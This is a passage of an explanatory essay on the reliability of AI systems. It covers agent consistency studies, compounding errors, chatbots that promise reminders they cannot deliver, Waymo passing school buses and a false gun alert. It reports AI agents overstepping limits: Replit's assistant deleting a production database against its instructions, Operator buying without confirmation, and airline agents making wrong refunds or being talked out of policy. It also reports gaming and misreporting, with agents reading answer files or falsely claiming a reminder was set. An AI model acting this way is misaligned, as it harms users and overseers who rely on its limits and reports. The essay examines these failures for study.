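An agent's outcome consistency is the mean of these scores over all tasks. With five successes in five runs, p is 1 and the score is 1. With four successes, p is 0.8 and the score is 0.6², or 0.36, so one failure in five runs lowers the score by nearly two-thirds. With three successes the score drops to 0.04, and an even split between successes and failures would give zero.

An agent that fails a task every time also scores 1. The measure is meant to separate consistency from ability, so a very poor agent can score highly. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website for the study, the least accurate agent completed 16.7% of its tasks but scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten other agents.

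An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of zero, so that version's consistency figures cannot be compared with the corrected ones.

### What improved in two years

The table compares three of the models on the airline tasks, using the tracker's score sheets *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

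| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration (1 is perfect) | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Runs that broke a rule | 64.1% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

Calibration and compliance with the rules improved greatly between the oldest and newest of these models, but consistency barely changed. Rabanser and colleagues found a similar pattern across all 15 models and concluded that reliability improved only slightly over two years in which accuracy rose rapidly.

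Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. On the tracker's overall leaderboard, the most accurate agent completed 80.0% of its tasks but had a discrimination score of 0.54, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying the fifth of its results that were wrong.

The airline results are less precise than they look. The paper describes five runs per task, but these scores fit three. With 26 tasks, three runs each make 78 runs, and 62 successes in 78 is 79.5%. No whole number of successes in 130 runs gives that percentage. If there were three runs, the published scores also reveal roughly how the tasks divided:

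| Number of tasks (of 26) | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in all three runs | 1 to 3 | 12 or 13 | 18 or 19 |
| Mixed results | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Failed in all three runs | 16 to 18 | 7 or 8 | 2 or 3 |

Claude 3 Haiku was consistent mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. The useful measure for an airline is the number of kinds of request the agent handles correctly on every run, which rose from at most three to at least 18. By this standard, reliability improved a great deal. The conclusion that it hardly improved depends on a measure that scores consistent failures the same as consistent successes.

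Five tasks in 26 with mixed results is still a lot for a customer-service system. Two passengers with the same fare and the same request could get different decisions, and the airline would have to explain why. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever a model allowed it, but this did not prevent the inconsistency.

### Whether better models would solve the problem

One objection to studying reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. An agent that completed every task correctly would be perfectly consistent and could accurately report 100% confidence each time.

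Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, and that current agents fall far short of it on realistic tasks. Below that level, it still matters whether an agent fails the same requests every time or different ones each day.

Their results also show that greater capability does not necessarily improve some aspects of reliability. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. One possible reason is that a larger model can do a task in more ways and therefore varies more between runs. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

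The objection is stronger for rule-breaking and calibration, which improved along with general ability. The study can't show whether capability caused these gains or developers trained for them separately, because companies don't publish enough about their training.

### Reworded requests and broken tools

Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their usual accuracy when tools failed, according to the tracker's measure of fault robustness. The agents varied more when requests were reworded without changing their meaning, keeping from 76% to 96% of their usual accuracy. The agent with the highest overall reliability kept 84%. At that rate, an agent that normally completes 75% of its tasks would complete 63% after rewording.

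The rewordings imitated how people type. For example, a GAIA-style question about the population of the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower became "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". A person would immediately see that the two questions are the same.

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than rephrased instructions. This may be partly because their test of technical failures was mild. The testing software introduced a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to the pseudocode in the paper, it then tried to recover from each fault up to three times. The chance that all three attempts failed was 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10%, so the agent would have seen a fault in only about 2% of its calls.

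The rewording test, by contrast, may make the agents look less reliable than they are. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, and the only screening the paper describes removed stray formatting and very short texts. If some versions lost a necessary detail, the agents' lower accuracy on them was due to the rewording.

### Wrong charges and refunds

In the airline tasks, GPT-4o checked whether the agents changed bookings without authorisation, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks, or let customers persuade them to ignore a policy. Wrong amounts, such as refunding more than the customer paid, were the most common violation in every generation of models.

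Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64.1% of runs, GPT-5.2 in 5.1% and GPT-5.5 in 6.4%. The last two figures are four and five runs out of 78, a difference too small to suggest that GPT-5.5 breaks more rules. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's rate is roughly 3% to 14%, and the true uncertainty is larger because the runs include repeats of the same task.

According to *AI's Reliability Gap*, an Arachne Mag newsletter essay based partly on the study's charts, GPT-5.5 committed medium-to-high-severity violations in 6% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in 12%.

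The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. The scoring weights each violation at 0.25, 0.5 or 1 by severity. GPT-5.5's averaged 0.6, slightly above medium, though this is based on very few cases. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

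An agent can also break a rule and still get the right result. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent skips the identity check because the caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller is the real customer, so the booking change is correct and harmless. But anyone who guessed a reference could get into an account the same way.

### Faulty tasks and narrow tests

The original airline test had 50 tasks, and 24 of them were faulty. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists the faults. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy. Some tasks were ambiguous or asked for actions that were impossible because the dates had passed.

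Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the 26 tasks that a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues had verified. Agents scored much better on these than on the full set. Their calibration also improved, because an agent looks overconfident if it does a task correctly and reports high confidence but is marked wrong due to an error in the answer key. Consistency did not reliably improve, so the faulty tasks do not explain the mixed results.

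GAIA also had problems in the earlier version of the study. The folder an agent could access contained a file with the correct answer, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies of the test. The researchers closed these loopholes before the final version and still found little improvement in reliability on GAIA.

The study covers only two benchmarks and used one set of surrounding software for each, though other software might produce quite different reliability. GPT-4o, which judged the violations, was much older than many of the models it judged. The researchers also point out that a temperature of zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. None of the 15 models dates from after May 2026, so the results don't describe the strongest agents available now.

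### How small errors add up

Handling an airline request takes an agent only a few steps, but agents increasingly do jobs that take hundreds. If each step succeeds independently with probability q, and a single error ruins the job, the chance of completing all n steps is qⁿ.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
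| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent's error rate per step must be about a tenth as high for it to have the same chance of success on a job ten times as long.

The same reasoning applies to the time horizons published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50% time horizon is the length at which it completes half of the tasks, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it completes four in five. If the agent fails at a constant rate λ per hour of human work, its chance of completing a task of length t is e^(−λt), and

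80% horizon / 50% horizon = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

A hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would, by the same formula, have an 80% horizon of 3.2 hours and a 99% horizon of under nine minutes. A long 50% horizon is therefore compatible with frequent failures on tasks that take a person only a few hours. If the measured ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is below 0.32, the agent fails fairly short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict, so something other than length must make some of those tasks hard.

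Few organisations leave agents alone for that long. According to Arachne Mag, Pan and colleagues found in February 2026 that 68% of agents in commercial use took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### What checking and retrying can repair

The simple formula is too pessimistic when an agent can notice and correct its errors. Suppose 1% of steps go wrong, but a check catches 90% of the errors and the agent repeats those steps until they pass. Only about 0.1% of steps then contain an undetected error, and the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to about 90%. Examples of such checks include automated software tests and database rules that reject impossible dates.

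Retrying helps less when the agent makes the same mistake each time. In the airline test, GPT-5.5 failed two or three of the 26 tasks on every run, and would probably have failed them again. Repeated runs give some indication of whether consistent or random failures are more common. In a banking version of τ-bench, according to Arachne Mag, GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 37% of single runs and in all four runs on about 21% of tasks. If its failures had been purely random, the second figure would have been about 2% (0.37⁴).

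On TaxBench, a test of tax work, GPT-5.5 Pro succeeded about 78% of the time, and its score for five successes in a row was about 29%. The second figure is almost exactly 0.78⁵, the probability of five straight successes if each attempt has an independent 78% chance. Either the model's failures were scattered at random, or the testers calculated the second figure from the first.

Checks can also miss errors, since software may pass every test of what it does and still let an attacker in. Arachne Mag reports that on SusVibes, a set of 200 programming tasks, the coding tool Cursor with Claude Fable 5 produced working code in 72.6% of cases but scored 29% on security. An agent that stopped once its code worked would have left any security holes unfixed.

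### Plans that run and still go wrong

In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) studied such hidden errors in a simulated kitchen. They gave six models 100 recipes and asked them to list every action, such as grabbing a knife or switching on a stove. A program carried out each plan and tracked every object, including whether it had touched raw meat.

The researchers distinguish immediate failures from latent ones. An immediate failure stops the plan, for example when it calls for slicing a lemon before anyone has picked up a knife. A latent failure lets the plan continue but harms the result. If the plan uses one board for raw chicken and then for salad without washing it, every action works but the salad is unsafe. Some latent failures, like contaminating the salad, are also irreversible, while others, like forgetting to salt a soup, can be fixed later.

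| | Plans with no failure | Plans with a latent failure | Plans with an irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 32% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 56% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 52% | 45% |

The low share of flawless plans exaggerates how badly the models cook. Many immediate failures broke the simulator's own rules, such as a limit of one held object at a time. People who wrote out every movement under the same rules would make such mistakes too, and the study has no human baseline. Some of the safety rules are also debatable, including one that requires washing dirty eggshells before cracking them, but the contaminated boards and the stoves left on are harder to excuse.

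Lu and colleagues then compared ways of improving GPT-5.4's plans. In a method called ReAct, the model is told the state of the kitchen after each action and can correct itself. In their own method, the model has to predict the effect of each action beforehand, check for hazards, and revise the action if necessary, without feedback from the kitchen.

| GPT-5.4 | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans with no failure |
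|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Feedback after each action (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Predicting effects and hazards | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

Feedback removed nearly all the immediate failures, but latent failures rose by almost 80%. The model received feedback when an action was impossible but not when a board was contaminated. The extra actions it took to correct itself also created more chances to spread the contamination.

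Asking the model only to predict the state of the kitchen did not prevent latent failures either, and its plans still averaged 1.13 of them. When the researchers asked it only to check for hazards, the average fell to 0.55. The model could apparently apply many of the safety rules, but did not do so unless the prompt told it to look for hazards. This remedy is limited because a developer has to know roughly what kind of harm to ask about. The results also come from one domain, where the hazards are familiar.

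Agents also do worse when they lack information. Human-in-Loop-Bench gives them tasks with missing or contradictory details, which they have to notice and ask a simulated user about. According to Arachne Mag, the first models tested solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three runs when they had all the information. When details were missing or contradictory, they solved 4% to 24%. The best later result was about 29%, by GPT-5.5.

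### Promises that nothing will carry out

A user asks an assistant to remind them tomorrow morning to pay the rent, and it agrees. If the assistant has no scheduling tool, it will not run again until the user writes another message. The reminder will not arrive, and the user has no reason to set another one.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, define an empty commitment as a promise of a later action that nothing in the agent's tools or surrounding software can perform. They also count two related failures, in which the agent falsely claims to have already set a reminder, or has a reminder tool and promises to use it but doesn't. Their test has 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks, later deliveries and remembered preferences. They varied whether the agent could schedule tasks, store memories or pass requests to people.

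With no tools and no information about their situation, four small open-weight models failed in one of these ways in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model. The stronger model usually avoided false promises by saying what it couldn't do or asking a question. But every model, including GPT-6.1 Sol, sometimes promised an action and never called the tool for it, even though it had the right one.

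These rates apply only to requests that invite a promise. The researchers searched two large collections of real chatbot conversations for such requests, but rejected every candidate on review. They wrote just over half of the requests they used themselves and took others from voice-assistant commands and customer-support questions.

GPT-6.1 Sol also judged all the responses, including its own, so its low failure rate needs independent confirmation. Its judgments agreed fairly well with the 400 human labels, and its errors were more often false alarms than missed failures, so the 45.9% may be somewhat too high.

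Unlike many mistakes, an empty commitment is detectable as soon as the agent makes it. A program can compare the promised action with the list of tools and see whether the agent made the necessary call. Tang and colleagues tried three remedies based on this:

- They told the model the facts, for example that it runs only when the user sends a message. This cut the small models' failures nearly in half where no tool could do the job, but had no effect where a scheduler existed.
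- They gave the model explicit instructions to call the right tool or say no. This removed most failures, but the models also refused more requests that they could have carried out.
- They ran a checker on each reply and had the model rewrite those it flagged. This removed even more failures and caused fewer unnecessary refusals, at the cost of extra computation.

### When the damage is real

A chatbot's promise can bind the company that runs it. Rabanser and colleagues recount how an Air Canada customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling to a funeral. The chatbot answered that he could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after the trip. He bought a full-price ticket, travelled to the funeral and applied for the refund.

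Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow refunds after travel. When the customer took the case to a tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and that he should have checked the information elsewhere. The tribunal rejected both arguments and ordered the airline to pay damages. A customer-service employee looking at the policy could easily have given the right answer.

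An agent with access to a company's systems can do damage without anyone relying on its advice. In July 2025, the AI assistant of Replit, whose users build software by describing what they want, violated its instructions by deleting a production database, the live data that a working service depends on. That year, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, also made a purchase without the required confirmation from the user.

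Both agents could easily have avoided the damage, the Replit assistant by leaving a database alone as instructed and the other by asking before spending someone else's money. But the Replit assistant's permissions allowed it to delete the database, so its instructions were the only barrier. Instructions only change the probabilities of what a language model writes next.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that systematic tests could have revealed these weaknesses before release. For Replit, they suggest rephrasing the instruction to see whether the agent still obeys it, and measuring how severe its errors are. For Operator, they suggest checking whether it ever completes a purchase without confirmation. The proposals are sensible, but the researchers made them after the incidents and did not run the tests on either product.

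Rare failures are difficult to find by testing. If an agent deleted a database in one of every 1,000 sessions, 100 test sessions would probably contain no deletion, but a service with 10,000 sessions a day would lose about ten databases daily. To catch the failure, the tests would also have to resemble the conditions in which it occurs.

A restriction outside the model works without an estimate of that rate. If the agent's account has no right to delete the live database, the database will reject the command regardless of why the agent issued it. Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which engineers can verify a small program that checks the agent's actions and, for example, stops it from deleting files outside its own folder. Such a program can enforce a rule about folders or spending limits, but it can prevent refunds to the wrong passenger only if someone has written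 down who is entitled to one.

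## Driverless cars and a school gun detector

A driverless taxi that misjudges a situation can hurt people directly, as can a camera that mistakes a harmless object for a gun. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, but they have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped for children.

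### Waymo's crash record

Waymo publishes a regularly updated comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers. The latest version covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The last two columns below are derived from the reductions the company reports.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers |
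|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 |

The counts include crashes that were someone else's fault. Serious crashes fell by 95% and the other two types by 82%. There were only three serious crashes, but even allowing for chance, the reduction in serious crashes is probably at least 85%.

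The difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, with 88 instead of 169. These make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the breakdown does not show how often Waymo's car hit the other vehicle and how often it was hit.

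### Building the human baseline

The crash rates for human drivers come from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo counts only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its taxis drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for them. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The company doesn't correct the human rates for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers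 look somewhat better than they are.

The baseline does not account for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night. It also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not show that the cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo does not publish a separate rate for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a reliable one.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to Waymo's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

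### Outside checks and criticism

Waymo conducted this research itself, but it published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and offers the data for download so other researchers can repeat the calculations. A second comparison, based on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, is not independent either, because the insurer Swiss Re led it in collaboration with Waymo. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent models.

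*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check that does not depend on mileage. It compares the mix of crash types in the reports that all operators of automated cars must file with NHTSA. If one type falls more than the rest, its share of all crashes shrinks. In Waymo's figures, intersection crashes make up 39% of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's own. The paper finds that this approach agrees with the mileage-based one on intersection and single-vehicle crashes. However, the mix of crashes cannot show whether there are fewer in total.

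Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) adds that inconsistent reporting leaves no common standard for comparing safety claims. That makes it hard to rank Waymo against its competitors, but missing reports are unlikely to explain the gap between Waymo and human drivers. Waymo would match the human rate only if it had more than five times as many injury crashes as it reported to the regulator.

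### Driving past school buses

American drivers learn to stop for a school bus when its red lights flash and its stop sign extends. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car passed in front of the bus, close to children getting off, and continued along the other side past the extended stop sign. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

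Cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded many more cases. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine since May 2025.

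Waymo explained the fault in a recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software feature stops the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It had caused no known trouble with school buses until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. The cars had often recognised that they should stop, but the rule against blocking priority vehicles then overrode the rule to stop.

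Waymo's engineers found the fault in October. The company sent a fix to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December, after the work was complete. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said it believed the update was sufficient and declined to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

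### Whether the update worked

In a letter to Waymo, the Austin school district (Austin ISD) complained of five more violations after 5 November, when the company had written that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a child who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. If these five were among the 19 recorded by 14 November, they occurred while Waymo was still distributing the update, and some of the cars may not have received it yet.

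That can't explain the violations in January. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, examined one from 12 January and released its first findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026):

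1. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.
2. Three other cars passed the bus.
3. The Waymo software sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who can advise the car from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus.
5. The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove on while the stop signs were still out, and the car behind it followed.

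This case apparently had a different cause from the one in the recall. The software had stopped the car and sent the right question to a person, who answered it incorrectly. Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the faulty release, so at least some of the earlier violations may also have had other causes.

The NTSB is also investigating a violation from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. The safety researcher Phil Koopman had already concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully fixed the problem.

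In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified came after the update was complete. The period after the update was much longer than the period before it, so this could be true even if the update reduced the rate of incidents. Suppose Waymo's cars passed 20 buses in the two months before the update was complete and 30 in the following twelve months. Then 60% of the incidents came after the update, even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to 2.5.

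Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the regulator's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. But that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation usually requires a camera on the bus or a witness, so the claim does not show that the cars have stopped passing buses. The available evidence suggests that the update reduced the problem but did not end it.

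### Fewer crashes and a broken rule

Waymo's cars can have a good crash record and still fail around school buses, because most illegal passes don't cause a crash. In autumn 2025, NHTSA estimated that the cars drove about two million miles a week. The 12 citations linked to the fault came over about seven weeks, or 14 million miles, which is roughly 0.9 per million miles. If each of those passes had injured a child, Waymo's rate of injury crashes over those weeks would have risen from about 0.7 to about 1.5 per million miles, still less than half the human rate.

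The calculation covers only passes that led to citations, and the true number was probably higher. It is meant to show that an average over millions of miles is a poor way to detect a serious fault in a rare situation. The cars' advantages, such as never driving drunk, reduce crashes on every mile, while the rule about school buses matters on only a few.

Human drivers often break the rule too. In the incident on 12 January, five of them passed the same bus. CBS News quotes Waymo's safety chief as saying that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year and that Waymo's cars do better. That may be true, but human drivers meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do, so a fair comparison requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. According to the recall notice, Waymo's safety board reviewed violation rates for human drivers, but the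 notice does not include those rates.

Waymo also said in January that its cars encounter school buses thousands of times each week. If there were 2,000 encounters a week in autumn 2025, the 12 citations would amount to about one per 1,200 encounters, a low rate that would still mean more than one error a week.

### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars all run the same software, so any of them could make the same mistake in the same circumstances. According to the recall notice, 100% of the affected cars have the defect. When a human driver passes a school bus, the reason is usually specific to that driver, such as being in a hurry or looking at a phone.

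The difference matters even when the average risk is the same. Suppose each of 3,000 human drivers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of not knowing a rule. About three will not know it, and almost never more than ten. Now suppose each new software release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that makes cars ignore the rule. Nearly every release will be free of the fault, but occasionally one will put it in all 3,000 cars at once. The average is three in both cases, but a city with the second kind of risk will see either no violations of this type or a sudden series of them.

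A good record with earlier software is also only limited evidence that a new release is safe. According to NHTSA, Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the August release that introduced the fault. Waymo tests new releases before using them, but its published crash comparison combines all versions and does not show how safe any one of them is.

Fines also affect driverless cars and human drivers differently. An Austin school police official named Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. "The Waymos were not learning," he said. A ticket to Waymo doesn't change how its cars drive until engineers find the cause and write a correction. In this case, eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the update.

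Because the cars share software, a successful correction reaches every car. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, and no owner had to visit a garage. No campaign could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers so quickly. But an update removes only faults that engineers have identified. It could not correct the remote assistant who gave the wrong answer in January, and a later update could introduce a new fault just as quickly.

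### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old pupil was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. Omnilert software, which the school used to search camera footage for guns, raised an alert. Armed police officers arrived, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon.

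Such a detector is a much narrower program than the language models that misread clocks, and people are supposed to check its alerts. According to the statements from Omnilert and the school, the alert passed through several hands:

1. Omnilert's reviewers looked at the image and forwarded it to the school district's security staff.
2. The security staff saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert.
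3. The principal, who had also received the alert, did not realise that they had cancelled it. She reported it to the police officer assigned to the school.
4. That officer asked the local police station for support.
5. The officers who came treated the pupil as a possible gunman until they had searched him.

The second human check caught the error that the first had missed, but the principal acted on the original alert instead of the cancellation. After that, each person responded to a colleague's report, and the police had good reason to take a report of a gun at a school seriously.

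Omnilert said afterwards that the process had functioned as intended, with rapid human verification. That fairly describes the software, which is meant to flag anything that might be a gun and leave the decision to people, but not the whole process, because the cancellation did not stop the police response.

### Why most alerts would be false

A detector that is rarely wrong about any one object can still be wrong in most of its alerts, because guns are so rare among the things people carry. Let g be the share of objects that are guns, s the share of guns the detector finds, and f the share of harmless objects it mistakes for guns. The chance that an alert is real is then

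P(gun | alert) = s × g / (s × g + f × (1 − g))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school district's cameras record a million objects in people's hands each year, that one of them is a gun, and that the detector finds 95% of guns.

| Share of harmless objects mistaken for guns | False alerts a year | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 0.9% |
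| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 49% |

In the second row, the detector raises no alert for 99.99% of harmless objects, but more than 99 of every 100 alerts are false. False alarms would have to be about as rare as guns for even half of the alerts to be real.

Human reviewers can remove most of the false alerts. If they correctly cancel 95 of the 100 in the second row, five remain, along with the occasional real one. But if school staff miss one cancellation in 20, the way the principal missed one, they will also act on about five of the cancelled alerts, and police will be called to a harmless object about twice as often.

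A detector can be useful even if a high share of its alerts are false. Checking a picture takes a few seconds, which may be worthwhile for an early warning of a shooting. The danger comes from sending armed officers before that check is complete, or after it has found no gun. One possible safeguard is to alert the principal only after security staff have confirmed a gun, though this would delay the response to a real one.

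### A measured rate and a single incident

None of the rates in this example describe Omnilert's product. Neither the company nor the school district gave a false-alarm rate when they explained the incident. Anyone giving such a rate would also have to say whether it was per camera frame, per object or per school day.

Waymo's crash rates can be calculated because the company has to report its crashes and because police and state agencies have long recorded crashes and mileage for human drivers. There is no comparable rate for its encounters with school buses. A similar record for a gun detector would need the number of alerts, how many involved real guns, and how many guns the cameras missed. It would also need a human baseline, such as how often trained guards watching the same footage mistake a harmless object for a gun. Without those figures, the Baltimore County case shows that the error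 can happen and how it got past the human checks, but not how often it happens.

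## Why errors on easy tasks matter for consequential decisions

Some of the eight cases have a measured error rate, but for others, such as the false gun alert in Baltimore County, there are only incidents.

| Case | Typical mistake | How often | Can the user see it? | Can anyone undo it? | Who could catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car wash question | Overlooks an unstated requirement | 80% of 530 runs by 53 models, February 2026 | Yes, on arrival at the latest | Yes | The user |
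| Counting and brackets | Gives a wrong count | The median model counted reliably up to 50 identical items | Only by recounting | Usually | A short program |
| Images | Misreads a clock or loses a path | GPT-5.4 misread half the clocks in one test, people a tenth | Only by looking again | Until someone acts on it | Anyone with the picture and enough time |
| Questions of fact | Gives a false, outdated or incomplete answer | Factual errors in nearly 36% of election answers in one test | Rarely | Until someone acts on it | Anyone who consults an official source |
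| Court filings | Cites a case that does not exist | 6.57% of GPT-5.1's citations in one test; over 2,300 recorded court cases | Only by looking it up | The filing, yes; a lost lawsuit, rarely | The lawyer, the opponent or the judge |
| Medical advice | Leaves out something the patient needs | Potential severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of written test cases | Rarely | Not always | A clinician who knows the patient |
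| Software agents | Refunds the wrong amount or deletes data | GPT-5.5 failed 20% of airline runs; only incidents for deletions | Often only afterwards | Refunds usually; data only with a backup | Software that blocks the action |
| Driverless cars and gun detector | Passes a stopped school bus; takes crisps for a gun | Rates for crashes; only incidents for buses and false gun alerts | Yes, but too late | No | A remote assistant or security staff |

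The rates can't be ranked because each measures something different. The last three columns matter more for deciding where to use a system. Someone who walks to the car wash on a chatbot's advice notices the mistake on arrival and loses a few minutes. A patient whose chatbot never mentioned a necessary test may notice nothing until the illness gets worse. False citations are an exception, because they are easy to check but can still cause a client to lose a lawsuit.

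The four main arguments for limiting the use of AI systems in consequential decisions because they make mistakes on easy tasks are that success on hard tasks leads people to overestimate how reliable the systems are on easy ones, human reviewers miss rare mistakes, different systems make the same mistakes, and averages hide severe failures.

### Success on hard tasks

A person who can solve differential equations can almost certainly say which of two decimals is larger. A person's success on a hard task is therefore good evidence that they will succeed on easier ones. Users who reason the same way about AI will skip checking the tasks that look easiest.

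*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this concern, though the 32 models it covers, released between 2020 and 2023, are now old. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named cities, answered science questions and transformed data, with 15 wordings of the request for each task. The researchers scored each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, the percentage of people whom other people would expect to fail it. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and a jumbled version of "acknowledgements" scored 97.

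The models did worse on questions that people consider harder, so human expectations were somewhat useful for predicting errors. But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. GPT-4 came closest to an exception on science questions, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty. It had improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Newer models also declined to answer less often, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong.

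The study left out models that use tools or extended reasoning. Zhou and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures from newer models, including the early reasoning model o1-preview, but these examples were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate.

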